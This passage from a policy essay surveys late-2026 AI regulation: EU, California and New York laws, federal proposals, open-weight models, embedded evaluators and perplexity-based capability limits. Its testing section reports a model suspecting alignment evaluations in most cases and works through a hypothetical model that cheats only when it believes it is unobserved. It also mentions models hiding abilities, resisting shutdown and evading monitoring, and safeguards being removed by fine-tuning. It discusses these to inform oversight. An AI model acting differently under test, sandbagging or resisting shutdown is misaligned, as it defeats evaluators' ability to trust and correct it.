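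The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are legally strong but only four months old. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, large enough to influence a decision about a release.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks (roughly, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage). They must also follow the framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also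 protects employees who report dangers.

California can hold a developer to its published framework, but the developer may weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, equal to about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of these plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Only California's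 attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a private group can only complain. The duty to follow a framework is much weaker if the company that wrote it can also decide what its ambiguous sentences mean.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

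So far these laws have mattered less than the export controls the US government used against Fable 5, and the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill.

### What Washington has considered

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

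The duty of care resembles the plan-based laws, since it sets a goal and leaves the method to the company. The blocking power differs because an official would decide on a particular model before anyone could use it. That timing suits open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But the official would need reliable tests, and Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run them. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

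The draft would also override state AI laws. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much power the federal government would get, which the negotiators had not settled. If the federal law is weak, the public could lose some of what California already requires, including the published frameworks.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies instead agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press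 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary slightly understates the audits, which would at least involve outsiders. A public promise can also acquire some legal force, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But a company that simply left the accord would probably face only embarrassment.

### Open-weight developers under these laws

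The EU excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk. Developers of the largest open-weight models therefore have the same basic duties as developers of hosted ones. The code recognises that developers can hardly monitor a model after people have downloaded it. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

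The code asks for safeguards that resist attack and mentions attacks by fine-tuning, but no published defence reliably survives fine-tuning. The Commission will therefore have to decide how strictly to read the code, probably in a dispute over a particular model. A strict reading would allow an open release only if the model lacked dangerous abilities in the first place, or if its developer could show that they added little to what was already available. A loose reading would let a developer rely on refusal training that users can easily remove.

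Someone who removes a model's safeguards usually won't have these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes far less. The guideline makes sense for a small firm adapting a model to its own work, and other laws may still apply to a criminal. But a regulator enforcing the AI Act would have to pursue the original developer.

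California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. Giving other people a model to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a company above both thresholds must publish a report when it releases the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe how Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. California would now require a report from a company of Meta's size if the model was large enough. A smaller developer would have lighter duties, even if its model was just as dangerous.

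### Testing a model that expects a test

Enforcing any legal limit on a model requires finding out what the model does, usually by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that oversight built on such benchmarks misses how models "perform for the test", and proposes governing through inquiry instead.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Testers can therefore no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in real use, although the figure does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected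 a test.

Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 tests, only the other 40 would show its ordinary behaviour. The testers would expect 0.4 cases of cheating and would have about a two-in-three chance (0.99⁴⁰) of seeing none. If the model suspected a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, it would cheat on 0.95 per cent of them, about 24 times the rate in the tests. Running ten times as many tests would not remove this error, because the extra tests would have the same bias.

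Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by copying them from real work. They can also find the internal values that accompany a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Outsiders who can only send the model questions cannot inspect or suppress these values. They also cannot read the records of what the model did for the company's own staff. Those records may be the best evidence, because nobody designed that work as a test.

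Safeguards outside the model raise fewer of these difficulties. A separate classifier is less likely than the model to behave well only during an inspection, so a regulator can put more trust in a test of whether it blocks forbidden content. The problem is most serious for risks that come from the model itself, such as the model hiding its abilities or resisting shutdown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

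Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting some evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

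Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements the company wants outsiders to follow: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents.

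OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR soon tested the arrangement at Anthropic. It published its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

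That right is valuable because without it, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all there was. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from trying.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard to dismiss, since publishing a faster way to train models would make the problem worse. A government evaluator with security clearance could see everything without publishing it, which would help a regulator even if it did little for the public. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on access, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot make them leave, while METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could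 make access compulsory and set the grounds for redaction, so that the company being examined did not decide them.

### Limits on how capable a model may become

The rules discussed so far concern what a developer does with a model it has trained. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose agreeing on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human ability.

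Constantin (2026) picks out two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

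They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The idea comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict a huge body of text, so progress should be measured by how well they predict it.

To calculate the score, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

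log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity. Suppose a model gives the next three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might give the same fragments 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a score that developers promised not to go below.

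OpenAI's published figures are logarithms measured on the company's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right fragment rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

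Small changes in the score have evidently accompanied large changes in ability, but nobody knows in advance which abilities a model with a given score will have. The scale also has no mark for human ability, although the proposal is about exceeding it. People are bad at predicting the next fragment of text, and in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small language models did it better than their human participants. A limit could set how much better than GPT-4 a model may be at prediction, but somebody would have to use other tests to compare the model with a person.

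Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws. If a developer halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, it can train a better model under a computing threshold but not under a perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who prefers perplexity to computing for this reason.

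### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He calls the score an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The score's most important limitation is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. This can add a great deal of ability without changing the score. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures for several OpenAI models, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also discusses.

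| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, the less capable of the two. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining score but reached 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

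Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can shift the test result by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. Developers are tempted to make their models look better than they are on ordinary benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. They could do this, for example, by leaving text like the test material until a later stage of training.

Honest scores can be hard to compare too, because models divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total score of 90. The first divides the document into 100 fragments and scores 0.90 per fragment, while the second divides it into 90 longer fragments and scores 1.0. A limit of 0.95 would forbid the first model and allow the second. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters, but differences in data would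 remain. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured their models on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends, as oaoage points out.

The third drawback is that a limit would encourage companies that could not improve pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That may be the more dangerous way to gain ability, because a model can learn to get good results by means its developers never intended. Lorica adds that companies could also look for better training methods while the limit held, then advance quickly when it loosened.

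The table is strong evidence against using perplexity alone. But according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki asked for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general ability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those are closer to what people are worried about but harder to measure, particularly the ability to evade monitoring in a model that recognises tests.

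A related weakness is that the laws' computing thresholds are a poor guide to a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations does count reinforcement learning and other later training. But even a complete count is unreliable, because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains, different kinds of training bring different gains for the same amount of computing.

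Neither company has said how anyone would enforce a limit. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check it or what the penalty would be for breaking it. Pachocki had been more specific in September. According to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A pretraining score is a practical place to begin because the evaluators already inside both companies could confirm it without publishing the training methods behind it.

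### Models released elsewhere

A limit that only American developers accept would still protect people in other countries, because hosted services have users all over the world. If California's law leads Anthropic to improve a classifier, that classifier will also apply to somebody in Nairobi who tries to misuse Claude. The law has no such effect on a model that a company elsewhere trains and gives away.

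The EU has tried to cover foreign developers by applying its AI Act to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. This works well against a company with European customers and revenue, but a developer in Beijing with neither could ignore a fine. The Commission would then have to turn to companies within its reach, such as cloud services that host the model, but people could still download the weights from a server abroad.

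China's rules would not fill the gap because they apply to services offered to the public in China. A company that trains its domestic chatbot to refuse political questions therefore has no similar duty to people who download its weights in Europe. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. Britain had no specific rules for open-weight models at the time, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration from the international summit in Paris that February.

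The problem would be worst if the government could block releases. Suppose Washington held back an American model for six months because of its hacking ability, and a foreign developer needed four months to publish an open-weight model that could do the same. For the last two months of the delay, attackers would have that ability without any safeguards, while most American defenders were still waiting for the hosted version. Blocking the release might slow the foreign developer too, if it normally learned from the American model once it was public. The government could reduce the harm by letting vetted security teams use the blocked model from the start, much as Anthropic does with Mythos.

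An agreement on capability limits would therefore need Chinese developers to join. One part of it would be unusually easy for inspectors to check, since anyone can run a published model on a text they choose and calculate its perplexity. But the result would be reliable only if the developer had published the model as it was right after pretraining, because later training changes how it predicts ordinary text. The weights would also already be public by the time anyone outside the company could do the calculation.
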